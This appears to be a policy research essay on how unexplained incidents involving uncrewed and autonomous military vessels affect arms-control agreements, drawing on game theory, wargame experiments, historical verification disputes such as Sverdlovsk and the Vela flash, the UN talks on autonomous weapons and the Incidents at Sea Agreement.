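The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a problem of this kind in 1984, using firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. When the market price falls, no firm can tell whether demand has dropped or a partner has cheated. In their model, the firms respond to any large enough fall with a price war of fixed length, then cooperate again. The firms never cheat, and each can work out that the others haven't, but they still have to fight the price wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable. George Downs and David Rocke later applied similar reasoning to arms control, where governments also can't fully observe what their rivals are doing.

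The harshest rule B could adopt is to end cooperation permanently after any unexplained incident. If there is a 10% chance of an incident each year and none are explained, cooperation lasts ten years on average, and about half of such agreements end within seven. If the two sides can explain 80% of incidents to each other's satisfaction, the yearly chance of an unexplained incident falls to 2%, and the average rises to 50 years. These figures assume that the risk is constant and that explained incidents do not damage cooperation. The second assumption is optimistic if sailors have died.

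The risk of an incident will probably rise as navies buy more uncrewed vessels. If it reached 30% a year, explaining 80% of incidents would give the agreement an average life of only about 17 years. Investigators would have to explain a larger share of incidents to keep that average from falling as the risk rose.

B could also be more forgiving. If it left only after a second unexplained incident, the agreement would last 20 years on average at the original 10% risk. If it left only when incidents came in two consecutive years, the average would be 110 years. But a hostile A that learned this rule could order a ramming every other year, and the agreement would survive unless an accident happened in one of the years between.

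A temporary suspension, like the price wars, avoids some of this. If an ordered ramming is worth as much to A as two years of the agreement, a one-year suspension wouldn't deter A, but a three-year suspension probably would. Accidents would then suspend the agreement for about three years in every 13, even if neither side ordered an attack. If the two sides could explain 80% of the accidents, they would lose only three years in every 53. Reliable explanations let B stay strict about attacks while losing fewer years of the agreement to accidents.

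### The temptation to blame the machine

If B forgives malfunctions, A has a reason to invent them. Suppose B accepts the excuse so readily that, if A is hostile, its total probability of ramming a ship in a given year rises from 30% to 60%. Once B realises this, a single ramming raises its estimate of the probability that A is hostile from 20% to 60%. The more hostile states use the excuse, the less believable it becomes, which harms states that have real malfunctions.

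B would struggle to catch the lie. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a rival could readily check an uncrewed vehicle's position, speed, markings and radio broadcasts, but not whether software or a remote operator is in control, which state controls the vehicle, or whether a contractor is running it.

Shugart suggests that the United States and China agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed vehicle has "gone rogue". A warning before the collision would be more useful to B than an explanation afterwards, because B's ship could get out of the way. It wouldn't prove much about A's intentions, though, since a hostile A could send the same warning before an attack.

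B could instead hold A responsible for the damage whatever the cause. If A had to pay the same compensation for a malfunction as for an ordered ramming, it would gain less by lying about which one occurred. It would also have a stronger reason to fix the software. But the payment would not help B's navy predict the next encounter, and if A were rich and hostile, it might even regard compensation as a reasonable price for an attack.

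Outsiders can also benefit from the confusion. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), an Institute for Security and Technology study of AI in nuclear command and control, discusses the "liar's dividend" that attackers enjoy when they poison the data an algorithm uses. This can paralyze decision-makers or lead to inadvertent escalation. An outsider who had spoofed A's vessel would benefit similarly if B then refused to believe A's truthful account.

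### Does ambiguity save face?

The case for leaving some incidents unexplained draws on Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), a book about covert conflict. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) summarises Carson's argument: states can control escalation by keeping their activities out of public view. Lin-Greenberg adds that drones make this easier. A government can disown a lost drone or say nothing about it, because there is no captured pilot to bring home. In October 2015, for example, Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of one of its drones, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia retaliated in Syria.

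However, this kind of secrecy hides an incident from the public, while both governments may know what happened. Russia knew without an investigation that it had lost a drone. After the ramming, by contrast, B's own government is uncertain. Hiding the incident from voters can spare B's leaders the pressure to retaliate, but it does not help B's admirals decide whether A's vessels are safe to approach.

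The two aims can be compatible. A could show its log privately to B's navy while both governments tell the public only that a collision occurred and that talks are under way. B's leaders could then hold back more easily, and its officers would have some evidence to plan with. The arrangement is fragile, because a leak would embarrass both governments. It also gives no evidence to B's parliament or allies, who may have to approve the next agreement.

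The ramming would also be hard to keep quiet, because B's ship had a crew. Lin-Greenberg argues that dead or imprisoned personnel make deniability impossible and increase the demand for action. Ambiguity may help more when both sides have lost only machines.

### Restraint after losing a machine

Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning with wargames, in which experienced people play out an invented crisis. Lin-Greenberg's experiment is the clearest on what a state does after a loss. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four randomly chosen teams were told that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.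 The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams would have chosen strikes whichever scenario they read, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. In the discussions, players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

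Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They chose a response on a five-point scale from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Deaths therefore don't fully explain the difference, and officers seem to treat an attack on a machine as a different kind of act.

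The finding does not suggest that B would stay calm after the ramming, because the machine belongs to the attacker. It applies better to what A would do if B sank the patrol vessel in reply. A would have lost only a machine and might let the matter rest, which would help contain the crisis.

The players' opinion of Katunia may have changed even though their response was mild. The drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks. One planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. Another wanted to raise the alert level of American forces in the region, and a third moved its flights away from the border. They avoided a fight but prepared for a worse relationship, as B's prime minister and navy might after the ramming.

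Repeated incidents could be a bigger problem than any single crisis. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. In a talk on the book, he described a moral hazard in which leaders start confrontations more readily when they are not risking their own people, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. Less escalation might reduce the near-term risk of war, but a long series of small incidents could still end an agreement that weakens with each unexplained one, even if none came close to war.

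### When players cannot read a machine's move

In Lin-Greenberg's game, everyone knew that Katunia had fired the missile deliberately. The American research organisation RAND dealt more closely with the problem of intent in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia full of autonomous systems.

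Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a turn-by-turn account of a war game in which China's decision-support AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The move bewildered the American players, who could see no point in it. The blockade failed, and China turned to unrestricted submarine operations that sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. China then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

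This suggests that a move chosen by software can confuse a rival even if nothing has malfunctioned. It also complicates Lin-Greenberg's finding. Attacking uncrewed targets may have seemed minor to the Chinese side because nobody would die, but the attacks provoked a response that killed people. One game can show that such a sequence is plausible, but not how likely it is.

RAND also found that players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. In one turn, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. A real rival might not notice such a signal because, according to CNAS, outsiders can't readily verify whether a system is under remote or autonomous control.

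According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND concluded that escalation was least likely when humans made the decisions and machines did the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and humans were in harm's way. The ramming resembles the second arrangement, except that the software making the decisions belongs to state A and the sailors who get hurt belong to state B.

### Exercises with agreements and malfunctions

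CNAS ran an exercise with the Hoover Institution on confidence-building measures. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written by a participant whose organisation had funded the project, describes the design. The scenario was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and the United States sending forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous vehicles in the area. The players included current and former officials, military officers and AI experts. Organisers divided them into groups and asked how the crisis would develop if different measures had been in place beforehand.

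Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart, who convened the exercise, says the US would concede little because it would probably program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway. Unilateral rules might also help with attribution, because a sudden turn by a normally predictable American vessel would be easier to recognise as a fault. However, a suspicious rival could assume that someone had ordered the turn.

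Shugart is less hopeful about confidence-building measures in a serious crisis. He writes that scenario exercises indicate they may be ineffective by then, but that uncrewed systems could themselves be stabilising, because a state can lose one without feeling forced to escalate. If he is right, the measures are mainly useful in ordinary times, which is also when a series of unexplained incidents would weaken them. The exercise could not test whether unresolved incidents weaken agreements, because it examined only how existing agreements affect a crisis.

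*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment in which a malfunction matters most. The researchers put 214 national security experts in 48 teams and asked them to advise the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced a crowd of small vessels from China's maritime militia. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told each team about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, and it had misfired, causing casualties among the militia. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended.

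China's reaction affected the teams' choices, which differed depending on whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo. The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect on those choices.

The teams' earlier attitudes carried over too. Of those that had chosen aggressive actions in the first move, about 94% did so again after the misfire. Among teams that had started with de-escalatory actions, about 65% now chose aggressive ones, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Many players chose aggressive options even though all of them knew for certain that their own side had caused the harm by accident. If A's leaders behaved like this after the ramming, B would see an apology accompanied by a military build-up and might reasonably doubt the apology.

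The experiment therefore tests the position of A, the owner of the faulty machine. It does not test how B would react if a government it distrusts said that a weapon had misfired. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise offers an indirect hint, because its players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. Officers who discount their own computers might discount a rival's computer records even more, but the players did not judge any such records.

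Surveys of the public have also looked at error. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments with a representative American sample. They varied the machine's autonomy and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators for a mistake that killed civilians. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examines whether the risk of accidents and doubts about who would be responsible affect attitudes to "killer robots". Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks. This makes it slightly more likely that the publics of two rival states would understand a malfunction story in roughly the same way. But supporting a weapon, or blaming its operator, is different from believing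 a foreign government's account of an accident.

None of these experiments measured whether an unexplained incident has lasting effects on trust in arms control. They recorded how players would respond to a crisis or what people thought of a weapon, but did not follow participants long enough to learn whether they would believe the rival's next notification, accept its inspectors or sign another agreement.

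A direct test would put teams of players in B's position. All would read about the same ramming and the same claim of a malfunction, but only half would receive a credible log. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask each team whether to renew an agreement with A. If 70% of teams with the log and 50% of teams without it chose to renew, the researchers would need roughly 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total.

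## What have unexplained incidents done to arms-control verification?

The best evidence on whether unexplained incidents damage later agreements is historical, since there is no experiment to settle the question. Governments have argued for decades over deaths, flashes and tremors that might have been signs of treaty breaches. None of the cases below involved AI, but in each a government had to judge another's compliance from an event it couldn't fully explain.

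### How an event becomes a compliance dispute

A compliance dispute starts when a satellite, a seismic station or a group of refugees provides a sign that something has happened. Any monitoring system sensitive enough to catch small violations will also pick up natural events, so detection alone rarely settles whether a violation occurred. The state that noticed the event asks the suspected state for an explanation, and somebody then has to judge whether the answer is good enough. Finally, the accuser may drop the matter, protest, demand an inspection or leave the agreement.

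Disputes often stall because many agreements provide no workable way to decide whether a member has broken them. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, promise to consult each other about problems. A member that suspects a breach can also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself. No member made such a complaint until 2022, when Russia filed one against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an inquiry.

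The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 sets out a much better procedure, but nobody can use it because the treaty has never entered into force. A suspected state would have 48 hours to answer a request for clarification, and inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed.

| Event | Agreement at stake | Time without a shared account | What happened to the agreement |
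|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Biological Weapons Convention | 13 years | Survived, and gained voluntary reporting |
| "Yellow rain" in South-East Asia, from the late 1970s | Biological Weapons Convention and 1925 Geneva Protocol | Never formally settled | Both survived |
| Vela flash, 1979 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 47 years so far | Survived |
| Alleged Chinese nuclear test, 2020 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | In public dispute since February 2026 | Still not in force |

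### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. At least 66 died. The story reached the West through émigrés, and in March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government to explain. Soviet officials replied within days that the victims had caught the disease from contaminated meat.

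The meat explanation was false but credible, because anthrax did occur among animals in the region and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records that could have disproved it. In 1988, Soviet doctors toured the United States to present it along with autopsy findings. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. State B would be in a similar position if state A gave it a log of the ramming that could easily have been forged.

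Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, said in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, but he gave few details. Meselson and colleagues published detailed evidence in *Science* in 1994. They had visited the city, interviewed families and mapped where 77 patients had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow zone running about four kilometres south from a military microbiology facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. The researchers estimated that the escaped spores may have weighed less than a gram.

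The 1979 release of anthrax spores at Sverdlovsk was an accident, but the facility belonged to a huge secret weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited. An honest Soviet report of the accident would therefore have exposed the violation. A state that is hiding a violation has a reason to lie even about its innocent mistakes. The earlier calculation made the same assumption, which is why a log was so reassuring there.

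There is little evidence that the outbreak itself did much harm to the convention. The United States made its accusation during the convention's first review conference, which still ended with an agreed declaration. It had given up biological weapons in 1969 and would have gained little by leaving the convention. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year, including reports of unusual disease outbreaks, which Sverdlovsk had given them an obvious reason to want. The exchange was weak because for many years fewer than half of the members took part.

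Relations were also already bad. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan about three months before the US request, and President Carter had responded by asking the Senate to set aside the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Even without the outbreak, the West would probably have learned of the germ programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected to Britain. Sverdlovsk gave the United States well-founded suspicions some nine years before that. The hidden programme did more damage than the outbreak. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely over access to military laboratories.

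### Yellow rain

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that Soviet allies were using mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, in South-East Asia. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The State Department later attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

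Meselson, the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues proposed instead that the yellow spots on the samples were bee feces. The spots consisted largely of pollen, and many of the grains were hollow, as they would be after a bee had digested them. Asian honeybees sometimes leave the nest in large numbers and defecate together, and in 1984 one such shower fell on the researchers in Thailand. A British government laboratory tested samples and found none of the toxins.

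American officials replied that the attackers might have added pollen to the poison. This was possible, but it meant that even strong evidence that bees had made the spots no longer counted against an attack. UN experts who investigated the allegations in 1981 and 1982 could neither prove nor dismiss them. Most scientists who have studied the samples now accept that bees made the spots, but that does not explain every illness the refugees described. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer argued in 2007 that the medical and other records support an attack with some toxic agent. The United States has never withdrawn the charge.

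The accusation helped produce a new way to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks, and it led no state to abandon the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of those weapons in war. In December 1982 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general to investigate future allegations with the help of qualified experts, and UN inspectors used this mechanism in Syria in 2013. Investigators still need the cooperation of whoever controls the site, so the mechanism would have been little help to refugees whose evidence was in Laos.

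In January 1984, President Reagan sent Congress a report that made seven charges against the Soviet Union. One combined Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, while others concerned a prohibited radar and hidden missile-test data. This is probably the best evidence that an unresolved incident can damage unrelated agreements, because members of Congress who heard that Moscow had cheated on biological weapons had another reason to doubt its compliance with missile agreements.

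However, the breaches Reagan complained of when he stopped observing the SALT II limits in 1986 mostly concerned missiles. The next year he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors stationed at missile plants. The two governments still had no shared explanation for the anthrax deaths or yellow rain. These unresolved cases may have made Washington insist on stricter inspections, but they did not prevent an agreement once a Soviet leader was willing to accept such inspections.

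### Agreements that outlasted the mystery

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because the expanding shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded the pattern many times before, always from a known test. Suspicion fell on Israel, possibly with South African help. Both countries were parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

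Carter's White House convened a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded oddly different signals, and the panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not nuclear. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the ageing satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. Many government scientists disagreed. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon. In 2018, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright found support for a test in underwater sound recordings and radioactive iodine in Australian sheep. The public evidence now favours a nuclear explosion, but no government has admitted to one.

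The Vela flash did not harm the treaty. The United States would have been the main accuser, and it did not want to accuse Israel while Carter was trying to protect the peace between Israel and Egypt. The flash is therefore a weak test of the thesis. It shows that an agreement can survive an unexplained event when the state with the best evidence prefers not to know what happened, but it tells us less about rivals who are looking for signs of cheating.

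There was also a series of accidents between rivals under the same treaty. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the tester's borders. In January 1965 a Soviet underground explosion released debris that the United States detected outside Soviet territory. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government answered that the amount was too small to matter. The United States let the dispute fade. Some of its own tests also leaked, and both governments wanted to keep testing underground, so neither had much to gain from a strict reading of the rule.

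Another dispute was over how to measure the size of underground nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited them to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its tremor, but the old, hard rock under the Soviet test site carries waves better than the rock in Nevada. By commonly used formulas, someone who applied the Nevada figures without correction would mistake a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test for one about three times as large. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules. The experiment could not settle the size of every past test, but it gave both sides a better way to interpret later ones.

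Two navies that both had accidents with autonomous vessels might likewise tolerate some of them, but only if both wanted the agreement for its own sake and the accidents were minor, like the radioactive dust over an empty sea, which killed nobody. CNAS cites a deadlier case, in which India and China had agreements restricting forces along their disputed border but still clashed there in 2020. The rules may have saved lives, since the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, but cooperation continued to break down afterwards. CNAS argues from such cases that one violation can cascade through an entire set of agreements. The fighting grew out of a serious territorial dispute, though, so it is difficult to say how much of the later breakdown the violation itself caused.

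### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the tremor. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation when the Polish institute PISM published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) eleven days later. The paper added that the accusation fit earlier speculation by outside experts.

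The CTBTO, the test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of sensors even though the treaty is not in force. Its head, Robert Floyd, answered the same day that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (CTBTO, 2026). According to Deep Cuts, an arms-control research group, he also said the network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement to refute the charge in an interview published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

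On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the signal as that of a tiny earthquake. Floyd then said in a second statement that the CTBTO's network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that they were far too weak for anyone to establish their cause from its data alone. The coordinates he gave put them nearly 60 kilometres apart, which would be odd for a single explosion, but position estimates for such small events can be very inaccurate.

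A small natural tremor, a conventional blast and a banned nuclear test could all produce similar seismic readings, so the magnitude does little to distinguish them. By a formula that seismologists developed for hard rock at the former Soviet test site, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary underground explosion of about 5 tonnes of TNT. Decoupling the explosion by setting it off in an ideal cavity might weaken the signal about 70-fold, so an explosion of a few hundred tonnes could leave the same trace. These figures are rough, because the formula comes from much larger tests and is less reliable at this size. The US accusation that China used decoupling is hard to refute, because decoupling would produce a weak signal.

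Both sides could look at the same international data, but they did not agree on what had happened. China treated the lack of a detection as proof that nothing had happened. The United States had a real signal but not enough public evidence to show that it came from a bomb. Floyd noted that the treaty has mechanisms for this sort of dispute, but that nobody can use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. The United States and China are among the countries that have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

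It is unclear how much harm the incident itself has done, because the United States already doubted China's restraint. Its arms-control compliance report raised concerns about Lop Nur in April 2020, two months before the event. In October 2025, President Trump announced that the US would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before making his accusation, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that China's government accused the US of "fabricating a pretext for resuming nuclear testing".

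The order of events favours the sceptics. The tremor was in the data for more than five years without a public quarrel, and the accusation came after American policy changed. An unresolved event can therefore go unused until a government has a reason to bring it up. It may still do damage then, because a charge that nobody can disprove makes it easier to argue for new tests and harder to argue for ratifying the treaty. Before the spring 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) proposed the modest remedy of consultations and confidence-building at former test sites. Visits might clarify what is happening at Lop Nur now, but they would probably reveal less about the 2020 tremor.

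### What outsiders could check about military AI

A limit on military AI would have no equivalent of the seismic networks that detect nuclear tests. CNAS's 2024 report sorts the features of uncrewed vehicles by whether a rival could verify them, and recommends basing agreements on the verifiable ones.

| Outsiders can usually check | Outsiders can't readily check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether a remote operator or software is in control |
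| Markings and lights | What it will do if a rival attacks it or comes very close |
| Voice warnings and digital broadcasts | Which state owns or controls it, in some cases |
| Weapons, if they are visible | Whether a contractor runs it for a state, or whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
| Behaviour in routine encounters | How many are in an area, and how the owner will react to losing one |

Most of the limits proposed for military AI depend on things that outsiders can't observe. A December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, would have had states restrict where such weapons operate, for how long, and how many attacks they make. Outsiders could observe some of that. The draft also called for human judgement and control, and for measures to ensure that a weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon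 that complied with these last two provisions would look the same from the outside as one that didn't, at least until something went wrong.

Incidents would therefore give a rival one of its few chances to see evidence about the hidden features. Suppose A has promised that a human will approve every attack. B jams the radio link to one of A's boats, and the boat fires anyway. B now has fairly good evidence that no operator approved the shot at that moment, although an officer might have approved the target before the link failed. An accident could expose a real breach, as it did at Sverdlovsk.

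More often the evidence would mislead B. Humans also attack the wrong ships, so B could be wrong to conclude from such an attack that the boat was acting on its own. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is cheating by letting software decide, and that A's boats make the same number of attacks either way. If software hits the wrong target twice as often as a human-approved system, a wrongful attack should raise B's estimate to 33%. If software makes half as many mistakes, the same attack should lower it to 11%. B can't tell whether to raise or lower its estimate without knowing the error rate of A's software, which A has good military reasons to keep secret.

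A clean incident record is weak evidence that a state is complying with an agreement. A state with excellent software might cheat for years without an incident, and badly trained operators could cause several in a state that complies. Judging compliance by incidents would therefore partly measure competence, and it would give governments an incentive to hide accidents that broke no rule.

B could try to create its own evidence by sailing close to A's boats to see how they react. CNAS calls this collecting "stimulative intelligence", and it can reveal an autonomous boat's programming or a remote crew's training. But it could also cause the next collision, and A could change the software the following week. The report's advice to leave uncheckable features out of agreements is therefore sensible, as rivals with little trust will suspect violations whether or not they occur. However, an agreement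 limited to lights, distances and broadcasts would not cover what worries people most, namely whether a human decides to kill.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Most members had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the decision doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding.

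The talks will build on a report that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the agreed definition depends on what a weapon can do. The category could therefore include a boat that a human was steering at the time of an incident. The post also notes that networked sensors, software and weapons can combine differently from one attack to the next, so it is not always clear in advance what belongs to the system. An investigator might have to work that out afterwards from the owner's files.

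A rival would find one distinction in the text especially hard to verify. On the day the group adopted the report, the chair recorded an understanding of the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears to mark an exception. In the United Nations transcript, he explains that it means a group that military personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If personnel specify only a class of target and the system picks the objects within it, the system stays in the category. A ship's crew under attack could not tell which kind of instruction the weapon had received.

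The December 2025 draft covered investigation in one sentence, which required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. The draft did not require states to keep logs or other records, and it gave no role to the rival or any outside body. Under such a clause, A would investigate its own weapon and could keep the findings secret, as Polish prosecutors did with their conclusion about the drones.

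The final negotiations seem to have weakened even the investigation clause. In September the chair told delegates that he had reduced paragraph 46 to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He did not name the paragraph's subject, but its position suggests that it was this clause. His later summary of the adopted elements, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, listed responsibility and accountability but did not mention verification. Turkey put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and Russia said that each state should decide for itself how humans control these weapons.

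These are opening positions in a two-year process, and the final instrument could be stronger. But the draft's investigation clause would not cover the ramming, because it applied only to possible violations of the laws of war, and A and B are at peace. A separate arrangement might cover it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the White House's term for very advanced AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that the channel comes with no means of verification or enforcement. China could use it to report that one of its boats had malfunctioned, and the US would have to decide whether to believe the report.

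## Why did the Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and would it work for uncrewed systems?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, and proposals for uncrewed vessels often start from it. Afterwards, the two hostile navies behaved more safely around each other without having to agree on why a particular encounter had gone wrong. Not needing to agree on the cause would help in a dispute like the ramming, where state A may be unable to explain what its own vessel did.

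For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet crews harassed each other by aiming guns, flying low over decks and pushing ships aside with their hulls (known to sailors as "shouldering"). In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea during another close pass of the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone on the plane, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions, which Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from political attention.

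### What the two navies promised

Under the agreement, captains must follow the international collision regulations, keep well clear of the other side's ships and stay out of the way of its formations. A ship may spy on the other navy, but it must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (quoted in Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*).

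Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. They also must not launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges. Pilots must not practise attacks on the other side's ships or perform aerobatics above them. Navies should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, who represent their navies at embassies, and meet every year to review the agreement. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

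Captains also have to signal what they are about to do. From 1974 the two navies supplemented the international signals with their own code, which a ship can send by flag, lamp or radio. Signaling a turn in advance makes it much easier to interpret. If a ship signals a turn to port and then turns to starboard, the other crew knows immediately that something is wrong.

The agreement sets no fixed minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted them, but the Americans refused. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining about the omission, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement also applies only beyond the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from a country's coast, and it covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

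### How a review handled a dispute

An American captain who thinks a Russian ship has broken the rules first sends a message with the positions, courses, speeds and signals of both ships. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), its instruction to commanders, explains that Washington may use this message to raise the matter with the Russian attaché soon afterwards. Under the instruction, this conversation is not a diplomatic protest. A detailed written report follows within 15 working days and becomes the basis for discussion at the annual review. Units must also report Russian accusations against American ships.

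The instruction describes the evidence that has worked best. A chronology should record each side's signals and whether the other acknowledged them. Charts should reconstruct the ships' movements from early enough to answer likely questions. Video is "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation", preferably with part of the American ship in the foreground to show the distance between the ships. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are less useful, but a picture of a ship's wake can show how the ship was steered.

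Almost all of this evidence is about movements and signals. A film of a gun turret tracking an American ship is evidence of a breach whether the Russian captain was obeying orders or showing off. Intent matters for some rules, such as the ban on intentionally interfering with communications, but for most rules the reviewing officers could ignore intent and discuss how to stop the behaviour.

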